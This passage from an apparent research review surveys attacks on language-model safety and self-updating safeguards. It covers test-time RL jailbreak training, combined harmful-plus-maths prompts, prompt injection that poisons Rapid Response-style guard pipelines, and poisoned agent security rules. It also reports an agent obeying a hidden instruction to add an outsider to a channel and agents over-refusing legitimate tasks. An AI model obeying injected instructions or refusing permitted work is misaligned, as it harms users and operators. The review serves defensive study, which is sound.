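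The five models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained adapters for 250 steps on maths alone or 350 steps on the mixture. Each step used eight prompts, so each prompt in the mixture appeared about 21 times. A guard model then judged the models' answers to other jailbreak prompts from the same collection.

Training on maths alone changed the attack success rate (ASR) by at most six percentage points in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the remaining comparison, Llama 3.2 3B's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5%.

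The next table gives the ASR before and after training on the mixture. The "Llama artifacts" are jailbreak prompts that other researchers had optimised against Llama 3 8B.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
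| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Adding jailbreak prompts mostly made the models refuse more, with ASR falling in 13 of the 15 cases and rising in one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour is dominant. That fits the 12 cases where the model initially refused most of the prompts, but only one of the three where it mostly complied. In the other two, ASR fell from 74% to zero for Qwen2.5 0.5B and barely changed for Llama 3 8B. They attribute this asymmetry to the uniform endings of refusals, as in the constructed example.

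The single increase, from 82% to 94%, is also weak evidence that the attack can make a model more harmful, because ASR before training varied between tests on the same collection. The same untrained model had an ASR of 76% in the maths-only test, and Llama 3.2 1B started at 0% in one test and 18% in the other. The 12-point increase could therefore be noise.

Maths accuracy fell more consistently. The table gives accuracy on AMC, and the last three columns show which collection the added prompts came from.

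| Model | Frozen baseline | Maths only | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Every model scored 1.5 to 14 points lower with the jailbreak prompts than with maths alone. The Qwen models still beat their frozen baselines, but the Llama models fell below theirs in eight of nine cases. In the training logs, Llama models reused stock phrases whatever the problem, and Llama 3.2 1B often answered "0".

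Part of the loss may be due to less maths training. Khattar and colleagues used 350 steps to roughly match the 250 steps of the maths-only run, but on this mixture that is equivalent to only about 219 steps of maths. Less training cannot explain scores below the frozen baseline, though, so an attacker might be able to make a shared model less useful even with prompts that the model refuses.

### Harmless prompts that weaken refusal

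Khattar and colleagues also replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 harmless ones from UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions. ASR on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models.

| Model | ASR | Maths accuracy compared with maths-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 38% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 25% | −4.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 22% | −4.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% → 20% | −14.6 points |
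| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 3% | −1.5 points |

The last figure depends on which baseline is right. Khattar and colleagues report Llama 3 8B's accuracy after maths-only training as 11.0% in this experiment but 14.0% in the jailbreak experiment. With the higher baseline, the loss would be 4.5 points.

For an operator, this is more worrying than the jailbreak experiment because it needs no attacker, only the ordinary instructions that a general-purpose assistant receives all day. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for following instructions also makes them more willing to follow harmful ones. They cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), which found that training models to follow instructions can make them more harmful. In TTRL, however, the reward for an open-ended request depends on whether the answers share an ending, which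 is a poor measure of how well they follow the instruction. The explanation therefore needs a direct test.

### Combined prompts and the numeric filter

In the most damaging attack, each prompt joined a harmful request to a maths question and required answers to both. Llama 3 8B trained for 250 steps on such prompts, with the harmful requests taken from the Llama artifacts. Its ASR on JailbreakV-28k, a different collection, rose from about 1% to 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%.

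This can work because of the majority vote. An answer that complies with both parts of the prompt ends in a number, and answers to the same maths question often end in the same number. The harmful answers therefore often share an ending, which is unusual when the prompt contains only a jailbreak. The system rewards the whole answer, including the harmful part, based on its last line.

An answer that refused the harmful request but gave the winning number would also earn a reward of 1. The attack therefore probably depends on the model either refusing the whole prompt or answering all of it.

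Khattar and colleagues tried a simple defence, a filter that gives every answer a reward of 0 when the winning label is not a number. In the constructed example, the winning label is the end of a refusal, so all 64 answers get 0 and the prompt causes no update. With Qwen2.5 0.5B and ordinary jailbreak prompts, the filter prevented both the change in refusals and the loss in maths accuracy.

The filter checks only the form of the final answer, not the text before it. It failed against the combined prompts on both Qwen models because the winning label was a number. It would also be of little use to a general assistant, since most requests don't have a numeric answer.

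The combined prompts did not always work either. When Khattar and colleagues built them from JailbreakV-28k instead, Llama 3 8B's ASR rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its usual level. Training on combined prompts from JailbreakV-28k made Qwen2.5 1.5B more harmful, but training on ones from the Llama artifacts did not, even though the frozen model complied with most of those artifacts. In both unsuccessful cases, the model's maths accuracy stopped improving.

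The successful attacks also assumed a lot of access, because every prompt the model trained on was a combined prompt. That is plausible for a model that adapts to a single user. On a shared service, other people's prompts would dilute the attack, and Khattar and colleagues did not measure how much.

### Whether the results apply to larger systems

All five models were small, and three of them could solve only about five to seven of the 83 maths questions before training, so small changes in accuracy on this test mean little. TTRL's effect also depends on which answers the model already tends to give, so a larger model that almost always refuses might become safer or might start refusing harmless requests. Khattar and colleagues did not measure such refusals.

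They also set the penalty for moving away from the original model to zero, which probably made the changes larger. Shen and colleagues varied this penalty in a related method that rewards low-entropy answers instead of agreement. With a weak penalty, 99.7% of jailbreak attempts failed, but the model's score on general reasoning tasks fell by 5.6 points. With a penalty 100 times stronger, 93.6% of attempts failed. A penalty might therefore limit the harm from injected prompts as well, but also slow learning.

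The penalty might not be enough. He et al. tuned it and other settings for five label-free methods, and nearly all settings eventually reduced accuracy when models trained on a large set of maths problems. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, so they called test-time training a safe application. But they measured maths accuracy, and Khattar et al. found that training on about 130 prompts was enough to change how often models refused.

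Shen and colleagues deliberately used the same tendency to strengthen refusals. They trained models on 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety collection, and the share of jailbreak attempts that failed rose from 84.3% to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they reversed the reward, the share fell to 72.1%. They chose the prompts themselves, so the result does not show what would happen if attackers supplied them. They also warn that too much of this training can cause models to refuse harmless requests.

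Small safety tests can also produce false alarms. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited Qwen3-8B after it had trained on its own maths answers, and found that an apparent ten-point drop in refusals came from testing with too few prompts. Several of the changes that Khattar and colleagues report are about that size, so their tests need repeating with more prompts. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effect of harmless instructions, because the effect was in the same direction across five models.

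Other evidence suggests that the risk extends beyond majority voting. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared four models before and after training on tasks they had generated themselves. For every model, the share of safe answers fell by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points on all three general safety tests. On RedCode, a test of risky coding requests, the 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 31.3% of requests before training and 0.6% after.

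## Safeguards that learn from new attacks after deployment

Providers also have a security reason to update deployed models, because a guard model that never changes may miss attacks unlike those in its training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, an open guard model from Meta, on 100 harmful prompts. The guard caught 72% of them in plain language, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the same prompts were disguised in three ways that were new to it.

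*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, retraining the guard model by hand to add one new threat took 40 to 90 hours. Staff had to find the attack, label new examples, retrain the model and inspect its mistakes, usually several times over. They could handle three or four threats a month, while new variants appeared daily.

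A stronger fixed guard would help, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) warns that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked. Stronger guards also have drawbacks. An earlier system described in the same paper added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and blocking others like them soon afterwards. Their process has four steps:

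1. A person or a slow automatic check discovers that a jailbreak has worked, after the user has received the answer.
2. A language model summarises the attack's strategy and writes variants that pursue other harmful aims. Peng and colleagues requested 1,000 variants per strategy.
3. The provider fine-tunes the guard model on these variants, labelled harmful, and on ordinary user requests, labelled harmless.
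4. The provider adjusts the guard's blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was.

Peng and colleagues tested the process on six attack strategies against three language models, including GPT-4o. With one observed example of each strategy, the updated guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions. Training on more variants lowered the success rate across both groups of attacks, from 12% with only the observed examples to about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

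These 2024 results do not cover an adaptive attacker, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance. They also drew the harmless requests for training and for measuring refusals from one collection, so refusals might rise more on other traffic. Because the first attacks always get through, Peng and colleagues consider the approach inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause serious harm, and better suited to misuse that requires many exchanges.

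Anthropic has since listed rapid response among its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, alongside real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and a bug bounty programme. These safeguards are meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic activated them, it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and planned to "rapidly iterate and improve" its systems. Its 2026 risk report still lists rapid response. Anthropic also says that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 may change with feedback and experience of real use.

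*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) equates Anthropic's "rapid response" process with Peng and colleagues' framework, and Huang is affiliated with Anthropic. This is better evidence that Anthropic retrains its classifiers on generated variants than the label "rapid response" alone, which could describe several kinds of fix. *Rapid Poison* also reports that OpenAI has proposed similar systems run by AI agents, and shows that attackers can poison this kind of pipeline.

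### Training a defensive adapter during service

Rapid Response changes a separate guard model between versions. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the language model itself while it answers requests.

After each answer, the system adds one specially trained token to the text. A small classifier uses the model's internal state at that token to classify the answer as harmful or not. This check lengthens response time by about 0.4%. If the answer is flagged, the system stores the request with a standard refusal and trains an adapter to produce that refusal. The training data also includes ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The system also trains the classifier further on the flagged answer. In the published algorithm, the user still receives that answer, so the update helps only against later attacks.

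The table compares the frozen model with the updating one. Over-refusal is the share of ordinary requests that the model refused. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench hide harmful requests in images, I-FSJ puts harmful examples in the prompt, and GCG adds an optimised string of text.

| Attack and model | Attack success | Success in second half of test | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, LLaVA 7B | 100% → 1.4% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
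| FigStep, LLaVA 13B | 100% → 1.8% | 0% | 0% → 0.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA 7B | 99.8% → 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% → 2.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA 13B | 100% → 4.8% | 0% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| I-FSJ, Llama 2 7B | 99.2% → 2.6% | 0% | 5.5% → 0.6% |
| I-FSJ, Llama 3 8B | 94.3% → 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| GCG, Llama 2 7B | 21.5% → 7.7% | Not given | 0.2% → 2.7% |

The model learned to refuse FigStep attacks after fewer than ten examples. That protection barely carried over to MM-SafetyBench, where the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 84.3%. In contrast, training on MM-SafetyBench fully protected the model against FigStep, the simpler attack.

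Yu and colleagues place the classifier at a middle layer and restrict the adapter to later layers so that the classifier keeps working as the model changes. When the classifier read the final layer instead, over-refusal on Llama 3 8B reached 19.7%. They explain that updates disturbed the classifier, which then flagged ordinary requests, and the system trained the model to refuse those too.

The tests were easier than real service in one respect, because half of all requests were jailbreaks and most tests used only one kind of attack. Yu and colleagues report stable results with other proportions of jailbreaks and with a mixture of two attacks. Their scoring is also crude, because it counts an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a phrase from a fixed list. Any other answer to a jailbreak counts as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. The frozen Llama 2 model's over-refusal rate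 was 5.5% in one test and 0.2% in another, so changes of a few percentage points in that column mean little.

### Treating unfamiliar prompts as attacks

AdaptiveGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues built, updates a guard model with 137 million parameters whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data. It measures how far the prompt is from the nearest class of training prompts:

d(x) = min over c of √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

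Here f(x) is the guard's internal representation of the prompt, μ_c is the average representation of class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread around those averages. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations to the nearest average. If the averages are 0 and 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a prompt at 4 has d = 2 and a prompt at 20 has d = 5. In the setting that worked best, the system flagged any prompt with a larger d than 99% of the training prompts. Each flagged prompt triggers an adapter update.

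Yang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak, including encoded text, role-play and translation into Zulu. The distance test flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts. For each kind, the guard then trained on the flagged prompts one at a time, with 50 others held back for testing. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard models updated on the same prompts. When one guard learned all ten kinds in sequence, it caught every held-back prompt of each kind. Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard retains its protection against earlier attacks, but they tested each kind only while the guard was training on it, so the result does not show whether later updates weakened that protection.

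The larger problem is that the system treats unfamiliarity as evidence of an attack. Yang and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that the distance test also flagged about 33 of 954 plainly worded prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, most flags would be mistakes where jailbreaks are rare. The experiments did not measure how training on these mistakes would affect the guard, because every prompt used for updates was a correctly identified jailbreak. They also included no harmless prompts in the unusual forms, so a guard that learned to block everything written in Zulu would still have scored perfectly on the Zulu test.

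The trigger also misses harmful content written in ordinary language. Ming and colleagues later tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats. The trigger never flagged inputs in two categories, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could cause physical harm. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on these were 18.8 and 70.1 out of 100, where a high score means that a guard catches most harmful inputs and rarely flags harmless ones. It scored between 86 and 94 on the other four threats, but its trigger flagged only 20–60% of those examples, so Ming and colleagues supplied all the training data from their own system.

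### A guard model retrained in production

Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a system by Ming and colleagues, has been updating Sangfor's commercial 1.7-billion-parameter guard model since April 2026. Each update goes through five stages.

An update starts only after staff confirm a new threat, a requirement that Ming and colleagues value partly as protection against poisoning. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal testing, research papers and security forums. Customers also report new harmful topics, as when a bank notices requests for help with gambling. The system also calculates how far each live conversation is from its ten nearest training examples and groups the most distant conversations. Staff review groups of at least 30 and decide whether they represent a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

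**Data generation.** Three large language models produce about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they apply the same disguise to both kinds of request, so the guard learns that the disguise alone is not a sign of harm. For a new topic, they also write harmless requests about it, such as asking for ways to discourage gambling. AdaptiveGuard's updates did not include harmless counterexamples like these.

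**Validation.** Automated checks look for wrong labels and gaps in coverage. The current guard then classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or labels with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. On gambling requests, training on this mixture gave a false positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 8.8% for training on the hard examples alone.

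**Retraining.** Each round starts again from the original base model and trains it on the examples kept from all rounds so far. One equation in the paper uses the deployed guard as the starting point instead, but the detailed method and the experimental settings both specify the base model.

To be deployed, the new guard needs an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat must not fall by more than five points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates the data again. Results in between lead to an extra stage of reinforcement learning. After a second failure, staff take over.

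A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, including roughly two hours of staff time. From April to June 2026, SESG completed updates for 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages.

Ming and colleagues published F1 scores for six of the threats:

| New threat | Original guard | After the update for this threat | After all six updates |
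|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation causing physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The updates reduced both the share of harmful requests the guard missed and the share of harmless ones it blocked. The original guard missed 57% of harmful gambling requests, and the updated one missed 1%. With role-play, the original guard caught nearly all harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, while the updated one blocked 1.7%. On six general safety benchmarks, the scores after all updates were between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the original guard's.

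This is the strongest evidence so far that a guard can learn repeatedly in production without losing earlier skills, although it comes from the system's developers. They appear to have used the scores after each update to decide whether to release the model, which would explain why those scores all exceed 95. Tests on published attacks not used in training are more independent, and on three of these the final guard scored 92 to 97, compared with 71 to 82 for the original. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not cover attacks that build up over a conversation. The figure of 14 threats counts completed updates and does not show how long attackers took to get around each one.

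### Safeguards that leave the weights alone

A safeguard can also adapt without training a model. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores knowledge about attacks in three searchable collections: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies, and harmful answers. One language-model agent checks each prompt using the first two collections, and a second compares the answer with the third. The system regularly searches for new datasets and papers to add. When the second agent catches an attack that the first missed, the system adds the prompt to the known jailbreak prompts.

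GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, but it also flagged more harmless prompts (1.6% versus 0.1%). Starting with empty collections and learning only from its own missed cases, it raised its detection rate on prompts from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. It learned best when attacks reused the same wording and did much worse on two methods that rewrite each prompt extensively.

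The feedback depends on the second agent catching attacks that get past the first. In a test limited to jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the second agent caught only 15.9% of those that the first agent missed, so most would never have entered the collection. The checks are also slow, averaging 6.8 seconds for a prompt and another 3.6 seconds for an answer.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, change neither weights nor stored knowledge. A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method adjusts these numbers for one request:

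X ← X − η·g/‖g‖

X contains the prompt's embeddings and η sets the step size. To estimate the direction g, the system makes small random changes to X, generates an answer for each, and compares the answers' harmfulness scores from OpenAI's moderation service. It repeats the step until the score falls below 0.1, up to ten times. The adjustment is episodic, meaning it does not carry over to the next prompt.

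On 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, the moderation service flagged 218 answers from the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B and none after the adjustment, which took about 12 seconds per prompt. For Gemma 3 1B, the number fell from 278 to 59. However, Saglam and Kalogerias evaluate the method with the same score it optimises, so the results show only that it can reduce the number of answers the service flags. Harmful answers that the service does not detect would still pass. The method does not learn from past attacks, so handling a new kind of harm would require a better moderation service.

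### Triggers, labels and reversibility

The systems differ most in how they decide that an input is an attack:

| System | What triggers a change | Where the labels come from | What changes | How an operator could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response | A discovered jailbreak | Review of the answer; variants inherit the label | Guard model | Restore an earlier version |
| Test-Time Immunization | A classifier flags an answer | The same classifier | Adapter in the language model, and the classifier | Remove the adapter and restore the classifier |
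| AdaptiveGuard | An unfamiliar prompt | Flagged prompts count as attacks | Adapter in the guard model | Remove the adapter |
| SESG | Staff confirm a threat | Prelabelled requests or language models, with automated checks | Whole guard model, retrained from the base | Restore an earlier version, or retrain without the bad data |
| GuardrailAgent | A missed attack or new published material | The answer-checking agent or the published source | Stored knowledge | Delete the entries |
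| Test-Time Safety Alignment | A high moderation score | The moderation service | Embeddings for one request | Nothing to undo |

Test-Time Immunization and AdaptiveGuard can respond to a new attack within a few requests because they train directly on automatic labels, but that means they also train on wrong labels. SESG takes most of a day to respond, but it has several chances to catch a wrong label before training on it.

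Removing an adapter undoes its good updates along with the bad ones. SESG makes it simpler in principle to undo a single update, because each version starts from the same base model and staff can leave out a bad batch of examples. Ming and colleagues say a bad round leaves "no residue", which holds if staff reject the new guard before release. Once a faulty guard is in service, it also helps choose which examples to keep in the next round, so staff would have to repeat that selection too.

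## How self-updating safeguards can be poisoned

A safeguard that learns from attacks gets part of its training data from attackers. The operator can check that each example is an attack, but the attacker chooses everything else about it, such as its subject, its format and the names it mentions. If the safeguard learns to react to those features, it will misjudge other people's inputs that share them.

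A poisoned safeguard may block legitimate users or let harmful requests through. Too many false alarms may lead an operator to raise the blocking threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. An attacker may also want only to make a service refuse certain questions, such as those about molecular biology or a competitor's product. Operators are less likely to notice the blocking when it targets a narrower topic.

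### From 18 jailbreaks to about 60 training examples

Huang and colleagues tested both harms on their own copy of Rapid Response, which rewrites discovered jailbreaks into many variants and retrains a guard model on them. Anthropic's production version may have checks that this copy lacked. The attacker can only submit jailbreaks, and cannot alter the harmless training examples or any labels. Each submission must still make its original harmful request, or the pipeline would not use it.

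The training set had 6,000 examples. Half were ordinary chats labelled harmless. The other half were variants labelled harmful, which Google's Gemini models had written from three kinds of jailbreak. The attacker controlled some of the 300 jailbreaks of one kind, from which the pipeline produced 1,000 variants, so each jailbreak yielded α = 1,000/300 ≈ 3.33 variants on average. To poison a share p of N training examples, the attacker needs

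r = pN/α

poisoned jailbreaks. For 1% of 6,000 examples, r is 0.01 × 6,000/3.33 = 18. The pipeline uses each jailbreak three or four times, so those 18 become between 54 and 72 training examples. These figures are upper limits, because the attack does not work on every rewrite.

Huang and colleagues also write that one crafted input expands into "hundreds" of poisoned examples, but in their experiment it expanded into only three or four. The larger number is plausible when an attack is new, because Peng and colleagues requested their 1,000 variants even when they had seen only one example of a strategy. If that example were poisoned, a single submission could supply up to a sixth of a 6,000-item training set.

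Rewriting also lets the attacker change what the variants contain. The poisoned jailbreaks included instructions to the rewriting model, a technique called prompt injection. These led the model to output harmless text, which the pipeline then labelled harmful. When the submissions mentioned a chosen product but contained no such instructions, the guard flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions about it.

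Automatic checks on the submissions did not reveal the poisoning. A language model classified 97% of the poisoned jailbreaks as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones, so the poisoned ones would have entered the pipeline at least as easily.

### False alarms about a format, a subject or a name

A hypothetical example helps explain why poisoning 1% of the training set can be enough. Suppose 62 training examples mention a certain product. Sixty are poisoned and labelled harmful, and the other two are labelled harmless. The poison makes up only 1% of the training set, but a guard that blocked every mention of the product would match the labels on 97% of the examples that mention it.

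The table gives results for LlamaGuard 4 (12 billion parameters) after training with 1% of the examples poisoned. Without poisoning, it flagged almost none of the harmless exam questions used for the first four rows.

| Target | Harmless inputs flagged on target | Harmless inputs flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | Up to 23% in other formats |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | Up to 8% in other formats |
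| Questions in plain text | 91% | Up to 2% in other formats |
| Academic subjects (average of five) | 78% | 5% on other subjects |
| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of those that mention Claude |

The guard had learned the format rather than particular questions. On a different set of exam questions, it still flagged 85% to 100% of those in the targeted format. The rate varied more by subject, from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law.

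The attack's precision depended partly on training settings that the operator chooses. With smaller training batches, an attack on the name Gemini made the guard flag 98% of harmless questions about Gemini, but also 56% of those about ChatGPT and 47% of those about Claude. The guard still flagged under 1% of ordinary chats, so an operator who tested only on those would probably miss the problem.

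It was harder to make the guard flag ordinary requests in general. With 5% of the training set poisoned, it flagged 39% to 50% of the requests in four general collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. This fits the constructed example, because the training set's thousands of ordinary chats labelled harmless outnumber the poisoned ones. The paper's introduction reports up to 88% with only 1% poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

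With 1% of the training set poisoned, Huang and colleagues could also make the guard miss up to 96% of harmful requests.

### Screening the examples and changing the rewriting model

In the first defence that Huang and colleagues tested, a language model inspected each jailbreak for embedded instructions before the pipeline rewrote it. This detector missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks on average and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the ordinary ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 through, which would be hard to hide among 300. But the detector missed 24.1% of the jailbreaks meant to cause false alarms about coding tasks, so about 75 of those would be enough.

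Trying to remove the injected instructions from the jailbreaks the guard caught deleted the whole text in 35% of cases and left traces of the injection in another 56%. Discarding every flagged jailbreak would be simpler, but the guard would not learn to recognise a new attack if its only known example were among them.

The second defence replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. In the test on professional law, false positives fell from 98% to 0%. The researchers tested this defence on no other target and did not compare SecAlign's variants with Gemini's. They warn that a specialised rewriting model would probably perform worse than a leading general one. The choice of general models is also limited, since GPT and Claude models refused the task.

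Huang and colleagues caution against relying on either result. They wrote their injections by hand and did not adapt them to the defences, and other researchers have broken both Meta SecAlign and various detectors with adaptive attacks. Huang and colleagues therefore regard the success rates of their injections as a lower bound.

*SecPO* (2026) describes a method that trains models on prompt injections generated to get past their defences. It reports substantially better security against adaptive attacks than Meta SecAlign's training method. The added security did not make a 27-billion-parameter model less useful, as its average score on six benchmarks was 89.1%, compared with 88.4% for Meta SecAlign's method. A rewriting model trained this way might be harder to hijack, but this would need to be tested in the full pipeline.

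### When a real attack teaches too broad a rule

Training data can also mislead a safeguard when every label is correct. The evidence comes from *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a defense of the same name (SED) for language-model agents. After each task, a judge model reads a record of the agent's actions. If the judge finds harm, another model writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond. SED then adds the most relevant rules to the agent's prompt in later tasks. The agent's weights stay fixed, so this is not test-time adaptation, but attackers can influence what SED learns in much the same way.

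SED reduced the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, from 49.0% to 0.42%. But on another benchmark, even without deliberate poisoning, rules it learned from attacks raised the refusal rate on harmless tasks from 0% to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the judge marked some of them as harmful because their steps looked suspicious, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. Le and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules could accumulate.

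*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) showed that an attacker can cause this on purpose. In a simulated Slack workspace, an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model read content with a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful. SED should have learned to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but it could instead write a rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe.

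Noor and Jiang then froze the rules and gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as inviting a colleague, in each of ten runs. The agent completed 18 of 50 tasks with the poisoned rules and all 50 in the control runs. It refused at least once in every poisoned run. It still completed all the unrelated tasks, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so tests of SED's security would not have revealed the problem. The control runs also gave SED one ordinary injection to learn from, so learning from an attack does not always produce a harmful rule.

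The size of the effect is uncertain because the 50 attempts were ten repeats of the same five tasks. In a second batch, the poisoned agent completed 52% of its attempts, although every run again included a refusal. One poisoned episode was enough, and more episodes did not broaden the rule. As the agent did more harmless tasks, its success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and adding several people at once remained a problem.

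The attack works only if the agent first obeys the injected instruction. GPT-OSS 120B obeyed it, and later refused legitimate tasks as well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 ignored the injections, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. That protection may depend on the injection used. In Le and colleagues' tests on business and coding tasks, injections in content read by Kimi K3 succeeded 26% to 41% of the time when the model had no defence.

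### Teaching the safeguard what to allow

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to make the rules narrower. The first gave the rule-writing model a similar but harmless episode alongside the attack. The second checked each new rule before saving it, by looking for wording that separates a user's own requests from instructions in untrusted content and by trying the rule on eight generated legitimate requests. If the rule was too broad, the model had up to two chances to rewrite it.

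The table gives the share of legitimate tasks completed. For GPT-OSS 120B, it covers only the two tasks that the model could do reliably without poisoning.

| Condition | Nemotron | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SED | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless episode | 82% | 72% |
| With a check for broad rules | 88% | 60% |
| SED without the poisoned episode | 100% | 100% |

The original injection still failed every time under both methods. Neither method was clearly better, since their ranking differed between the two models. In the Nemotron runs, 15 of the 25 proposed rules were already narrow enough, the check narrowed nine, and one remained too broad. The agent still refused some actions that the rule explicitly allowed, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

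Noor and Jiang also found that SED could poison itself. Its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it. They did not measure how often this happens.

Five more direct attacks on SED failed, including forged evidence of harm and an attempt to crowd a useful rule out of memory. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a safeguard that stores text about past attacks, also found that refusals were easier to cause than missed attacks. At a 20% poisoning rate, false feedback meant to cause refusals raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 10.8% to 15.4%, while feedback meant to let attacks through raised the share of missed attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised false refusals to 32.1%, but missed attacks never exceeded 2.5%.

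*Membrane* attributes this to the guard using stored entries only as advice when it makes a judgement. Retraining a guard model changes the weights that produce the judgement, which may be why Huang and colleagues could cause both harms on a large scale.

### Speed, generalisation and human confirmation

Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid-response systems "cannot simultaneously achieve" fast adaptation to new threats, strong generalisation that keeps them useful for harmless requests, and robustness to manipulated training data. Generating many training examples from a few lets the system adapt quickly, but it also produces more poisoned data if the original examples are poisoned. The generalisation that helps the guard recognise new variants of an attack can also lead it to apply a wrong association, learned from poisoned data, to new inputs.

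This claim appears in the paper's impact statement, without a proof or an experiment that compares designs on all three properties. The attacks are strong evidence that one fast and general design was easy to poison, but they do not show that every such design must be. The Meta SecAlign result suggests otherwise, because changing one component stopped the attack on professional law and the process remained automatic.

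Ming and colleagues do not discuss that paper, but they make an opposing claim about SESG, Sangfor's system for updating its guard model. They say the update loop is "hard to poison" because staff must confirm each new threat. SESG's record in production is good evidence that it is fast and generalises, but they did not test poisoning, so they have no direct evidence for this claim.

Staff review could plausibly catch the attack that Huang and colleagues tested. Staff collect at least 30 examples of each new threat and write a description of what does and does not count as harmful. Someone reading a poisoned jailbreak closely would have a good chance of noticing instructions addressed to another model.

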